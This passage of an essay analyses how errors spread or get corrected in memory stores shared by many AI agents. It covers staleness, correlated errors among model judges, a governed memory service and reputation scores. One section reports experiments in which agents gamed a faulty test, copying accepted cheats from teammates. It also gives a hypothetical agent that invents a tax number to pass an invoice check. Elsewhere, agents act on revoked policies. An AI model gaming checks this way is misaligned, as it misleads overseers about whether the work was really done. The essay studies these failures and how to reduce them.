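A better remedy, which human organizations rarely have, is for a company to run copies of an AI agent on the same tasks with and without an entry, so that only the entry differs. But to detect reliably that an entry raises success from 80% to 85%, the company would need about 900 runs with it and 900 without. At 1,000 new entries a day, that would be 1.8 million runs daily. Companies will probably reserve such tests for entries that many agents use.

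### What curators can check, and when

How far checking can go depends on the kind of knowledge.

| How a curator can check it | Example at the wholesaler | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| By a query | Which field holds the agreed prices | Seconds |
| By a test or experiment | Whether a second attempt cures a failed upload to a carrier's website | Minutes to weeks |
| By waiting for the outcome | Whether longer payment terms keep customers loyal | Months or years |
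| Not at all | What a competitor intends to do next year | No amount of time is enough |

Nobody seems to have measured how a working population's entries divide among these groups. Programming agents mostly need knowledge they can look up or test, while agents that negotiate with suppliers or plan investments depend much more on knowledge they cannot check.

The case that engineers can solve decay is strongest where a query is enough to check an entry. GitHub planted false memories about code in several projects, and its agents consistently noticed the contradictions and stored corrections. In a live trial, developers accepted 90% of the code changes that Copilot's programming agent proposed with memory and 83% without. Neither result settles whether checking can solve decay, because the planted memories cited irrelevant or nonexistent code, which made them easy to catch, and the trial compared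 memory with no memory rather than checked memory with unchecked memory.

A query can also supply the replacement for a stale entry. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, a system that withheld exactly the stale entries, without replacing them, succeeded on 54% of steps. That was close to the 51% without any upkeep and far below the 72% with selective rechecking, which also records the new values. Even perfect detection of stale entries would therefore help little without a way to find the current values.

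Tests and experiments need more than read-only access. For example, a curator has to upload something to find out whether a second upload works. Software companies can let it do this in a copy of the system, where mistakes do no harm, so the engineering view is strong there too. It is weaker when the test involves people, because a company can't copy its customers as it can its agents. To detect a rise from 80% to 85% in the share of customers who pay on time, the wholesaler would need about 1,800 customers, the same as the number of agent runs in the earlier example.

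The case for a lasting limit is strongest for knowledge that takes months to check. Suppose a wholesaler needs a year to test longer payment terms. If half the lessons of this kind become false within two years, there is a 71% chance that nothing has changed when the result arrives. If half become false within six months, the chance is only 25%. Past data can shorten the wait if the wholesaler has already offered different terms to similar customers.

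When curators have to wait to test a lesson against the world, the wait limits how current their knowledge can be, and running more agent copies doesn't remove that limit. A population can still accumulate lessons that change slowly compared with the time it takes to test them.

Some knowledge can't be checked decisively. A curator can ask a customer why she left, but she may not say, or may not know. A curator also can't rerun last year's merger talks to see whether a lower offer would have succeeded. It can get around this by storing what someone said instead of what it seemed to mean. "On March 3 the buyer said she would renew" stays true, while "the buyer will renew" may be false by April. But the sales team needs to know whether she will renew, and a record of what she said doesn't settle that.

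An agent then has to decide whether to act on an entry that it can't confirm. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this depends on the action. An agent can reasonably send printed leaflets to a customer's address recorded 60 days ago, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable.

They also show that an unreliable check can be useless when the stakes are high. Suppose an entry has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a check is right 90% of the time. If the check confirms the entry, the chance of error falls to 2.7%. If acting on a wrong entry would be more than 37 times as harmful as doing nothing, even that risk is too high. The agent should decline without checking, because neither result would change its decision. If acting on a wrong entry would be less than about 1.4 times as harmful, the agent should act whatever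 the check shows.

Wang and colleagues tested a system that follows this reasoning on tasks where some facts had changed and some were impossible to check. By the paper's measure, it let no harmful actions through, but it allowed only 44% of the proposed actions. An alternative that ran every available check before deciding allowed 63%, with a harm rate of 24%. A population can thus protect itself from entries it can't verify, but this means leaving much of what it has stored unused when mistakes would be serious.

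## Whether a population that shares one store corrects errors or spreads them

When a thousand agents share a store, each one that reads a wrong entry could notice the error or act on the entry as if it were correct.

Suppose that each time an agent uses a wrong entry, it has a 1% chance of noticing and correcting the error. On average, agents will use the entry about 100 times before one of them corrects it. If each of 1,000 agents had a private copy of the `cust_price` note, the engineers' change would make every copy stale, and each agent would have to correct its own. The population would make about 100,000 wrong lookups, compared with about 100 if it shared one note.

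Sharing doesn't have this advantage when a single agent makes a mistake of its own. In a private store, that agent would use its wrong note about 100 times before correcting it. A population sharing one store would also use the note about 100 times in total, but would correct it much sooner. If no agent can notice the error, sharing makes the error a thousand times worse, because every agent follows the note instead of just one.

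Agents that have only the shared store to rely on rarely notice its errors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, had teams of six agents write to a shared store, then asked another agent questions that it had to answer from the store alone. When the store held one false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the answering agent repeated the claim 97 to 99% of the time. This held for Claude Opus 5 as well as three small models. When the store also held a true claim, the answering agent gave only the false answer 15% of the time and mentioned both 29% of the time. A single agent that records the truth can therefore make others much less likely to repeat an error, even before anyone deletes it.

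A store can get much worse if nobody corrects its errors. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes an agent that wrote to its own store in good faith, based on what it had read there, until 99% of the records were false.

### What coordination has to supply

The optimistic picture of copies that transfer everything perfectly assumes a well-coordinated population. For a shared store, this means that agents follow agreed rules for writing and report failures honestly, somebody has authority over each entry, and somebody deletes errors.

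Without rules for writing to the shared store, one agent may file a price under "customer" and another under "client", and a search for contradictions may never compare the two entries. Software can enforce some rules, such as a ban on overwriting another agent's entry, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such a ban protects only the operations it covers.

Authority matters when two agents disagree, because otherwise the version repeated most often may win. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude agents made 8.3 claims per run when they could read the store and 2.2 when they couldn't. Many of the extra claims openly relied on entries already in the store. False claims stayed at about 0.5, so reading the store increased agreement with existing errors rather than introducing new ones. Ten agents that support an entry may all have learned it from that entry.

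Honest reporting is difficult when agents don't detect their own failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment with 29,000 runs in which researchers put faults into the messages between agents, and 21% of the resulting failures gave no immediate signal.

Old entries are hard to delete because many systems keep them and only mark them as invalid. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement. In one example, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new one did not. None of the systems enforced the change in every case. Two returned both policies with the old one ranked first, and agents then took the action the new policy forbade in 42 to 44% of trials.

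Hiding the old policy solved this only until agents had recorded decisions based on it. When Shen and colleagues stored each of these decisions as an ordinary entry, later agents took the forbidden action 72 to 83% of the time, even though a filter hid the old policy from them. The rate was 8 to 13% when the memory system selected what to keep, because it discarded most of the decisions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the research it covers on how bad content spreads doesn't yet show how to find or undo everything that agents have derived from an entry.

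### A live test of a governed store

Margalit and colleagues designed MemClaw, their commercial memory service, to provide much of this coordination and prevent four failures. In these failures, agents read entries they have no right to see (leakage), miss updates (stale propagation), find conflicting entries that nobody has resolved (contradiction persistence), or cannot trace an entry to its source (provenance collapse).

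In their design, every entry records its writer, its history, its status, a link to any entry it replaces, and a scope that limits who may read it to one agent, a team or the whole company. A search first finds similar entries, then removes those outside the agent's scope, sorts out old and new versions, and adds the provenance. They tested the running service for each failure.

| Failure | Test | Result |
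|---|---|---|
| Provenance collapse | Trace 50 chains of four entries back to the start | All 50 complete, with the right writers |
| Stale propagation | Have teammates look for newly written facts | Found in 117 of 120 cases |
| Contradiction persistence | Write two conflicting values, 200 times | Conflict detected in 98 cases |
| Leakage | Search for entries outside the agent's scope | Returned in 72 of 164 cases |

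The third result comes from the near-duplicate filter, which rejected about half of all writes. Some of these rejections happened because the test's sentences were too alike. In all 90 cases where both conflicting values passed the filter, the service replaced the older one.

The leaks were more serious, although a separate test of 80 searches by agents from other teams found none. An agent could also fetch another team's entry directly if it had the entry's ID, because that part of the program checked only the agent's company. The company fixed this the next day, and 36 further attempts failed.

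The company tested its own product, on one account, and did not compare it with a rival system. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge this and report the bad results prominently, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

The tests also covered only whether the service handled entries properly, not whether the entries were true. If an agent wrote a wrong new price, the service would retire the correct old one. It could identify the agent that wrote the wrong price, but only after somebody noticed the mistake.

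### Ten checkers or one

Shared blind spots among curators become a bigger problem as the population grows. If ten curators each miss 10% of wrong entries independently, only one in ten billion wrong entries gets past all ten, while ten copies with identical blind spots catch no more than one curator would. Even if the ten share a blind spot covering only 1% of wrong entries, they will all miss at least that 1%, which is a hundred million times as many as independent curators would.

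Statisticians express the effect of such overlap as the number of independent checkers that a group is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the size of the group and ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. The group is equivalent to N independent checkers when ρ is 0, and to a single checker when ρ is 1. For any positive ρ, it is never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent checkers, however large it becomes.

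Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, who were often divided.

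Errors overlap far more among copies of one model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models for rough estimates of quantities. The errors of two answers correlated at 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and at 0.59 when they came from different models. Averaging the answers of 30 copies typically reduced the error by 1.7%, whereas averaging unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by 74 to 79%. Three rounds of debate brought the copies' answers much closer together but left their shared error as large as before.

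*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Both also found that large groups were worth only a few independent members. The methods differ somewhat, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Source | Group | Worth in independent members |
|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 copies of one model | 1.1 |
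| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from different models | 1.7 |
| Kohli | 9 judges from 7 families | 2.2 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 17 models | 2.9 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 judges | 3.5 |

A majority vote may be wrong even when some models in the group have the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that on 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models was right. Their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

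Better models may not reduce the overlap in errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. People's errors seem to overlap less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. People may therefore gain more from asking one another than agents do.

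In these tests, the models mostly relied on their own judgement. A database can help copies of a model overcome a shared blind spot, but only if they query it.

A shared store can also lead an agent and its checker to make the same mistake. Shen and colleagues had one agent act, a second state what the policy required, and a third plan the next step, all with access to the same store. In 341 of the 354 cases where the first agent followed the revoked policy, the second did too, although it had not seen the first agent's reasoning. When a filter hid the revoked policy from all three, none followed it.

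Agents can still correct one another if some of them have better information. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave false passages to one or more members of three-agent teams. With one misinformed agent, discussion was no better than a vote among agents that never talked. With two or three, discussion raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, though not for every model and task. A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points. A false entry in a shared store resembles the case with three misinformed agents because every agent reads it, so discussion and warnings may both be worth using there.

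### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

The essay about fully automated firms assumed that all the copies would work towards the firm's goals. Shared goals should prevent deliberate sabotage, but agents with the same goal can still teach one another bad ways to reach it.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. They had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a file that showed each teammate's last submission, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of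 those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated too. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the file didn't show whether the cheat had passed, one message in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the file showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

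These experiments are about conduct that agents saw in their teammates' recent work, not about a store of lessons. Cheating hardly spread through written notes. A new agent that received only a previous agent's notes cheated 39% of the time if the previous agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had seen an empty file. However, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that such cheating can also spread through shared memory, and that code review reduces it.

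Most of Vaid's experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so developers may be able to remove the weakness through training.

For the other models, sharing a goal did little to prevent rule-breaking. The agents had the same task and the same explicit rule, but most broke the rule once the file showed that this worked. A store that records only whether something passed could have the same effect. Suppose one of the wholesaler's agents gets an invoice through an automatic check by making up a tax number, and the store records a success. Other agents may then assume that this is the accepted method. Deleting the entry would probably work better than marking it as rejected, though Vaid didn't test deletion.

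### Gatekeepers and outside reviewers

One remedy is to let a single agent write to the store while the others submit proposals. This prevents clashing writes and holds every entry to the same standard, but the kinds of error that agent tends to miss can then appear anywhere in the store.

A shared store also needs a good rule for which claims to accept. Li and colleagues tested several. Rules that required two independent sources, after removing near-copies, rejected about 90% of true claims and a smaller share of false ones. The best rule accepted only claims from authoritative sources, such as an official register. Readers then gave false answers 6 to 9% of the time, compared with 22 to 47% under other rules that accepted enough claims for readers to answer. But this rule rejected more than half of the true claims, and when a reworded false claim carried an authoritative label, readers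 repeated it 70% of the time.

Knowing exactly which sources had copied from others didn't solve the problem either. A rule that used this information rejected every copy, but it admitted 95% of false claims that had a second, independent source, about the same rate as for true claims.

Another remedy is to have a different model review the entries. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, found that every model tested accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather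 than a different one. A small, cheap model from another developer was no better than the original model. The comparison is also less certain because the records of the same-model reviews are incomplete.

Even the mixed pair missed more than two fifths of the errors. Adding a check that doesn't rely on a model's opinion may help more. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), replacing one of seven code judges with the result of running tests raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points on cases decided by a four-to-three vote.

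### Reputation scores

Agents could also rate their sources. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a public service where agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards from 0 to 1. A new source starts at 0.5, and its score moves towards its average rating as ratings accumulate. One rating of zero lowers a new source's score only to 0.458, so a single careless or dishonest rater can't do much harm. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, so a source can't rely on old ratings for long.

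In simulations, the scores were accurate as long as most raters were honest, but failed suddenly as the dishonest share approached half. When agents avoided all low-rated sources, they stopped collecting evidence about them, and a measure of how well the system identified liars fell from 1.00 to 0.07. Warnings were also hard to find. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's real ratings by task, the right source appeared among the first five results 72% of the time, but only 34% of the time if most of its ratings were bad.

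The simulated honest raters always knew whether a result was correct, but the wholesaler's agents don't, so they would honestly give `cust_price` the highest rating for returning a plausible number. Scoring the agents that write entries would help little in a population of copies, because they would all deserve roughly the same score.

### Separate stores

A company can limit the reach of an error by dividing its agents into groups with separate stores. *Always-On Agents* reports that malicious content spreads more readily through shared memories than through independent ones. If 1,000 agents form ten equal groups, one agent's mistake reaches 100 agents instead of 1,000. But each group then has to discover the engineers' price change for itself. With a 1% chance of noticing at each lookup, the ten groups would make about 1,000 wrong lookups, ten times as many as with one store but far fewer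 than the 100,000 with private copies.

Separate groups also preserve evidence that a single store might lose. In the experiment with faulty messages, teams whose agents communicated as equals completed 53% of their tasks, compared with about 3% for teams organized as a chain or hierarchy, because correct information could still reach agents by another route.

Disagreement between stores can point to an error. If nine stores contain `cust_price` and one contains `contract_price`, a program can flag the difference and a curator can query the database to check which is correct. The company shouldn't settle the disagreement by majority vote, because the first group to discover a change is always in the minority.

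Separation helps least with mistakes that come from the model itself. If all ten groups run copies of the same model and each starts with a customer who has no discount, all ten stores may end up with the same wrong note about `list_price`. No alarm would sound, and a curator comparing the stores would find ten apparently independent confirmations. Using different models in different groups would only partly reduce this risk, because different models make some of the same errors.
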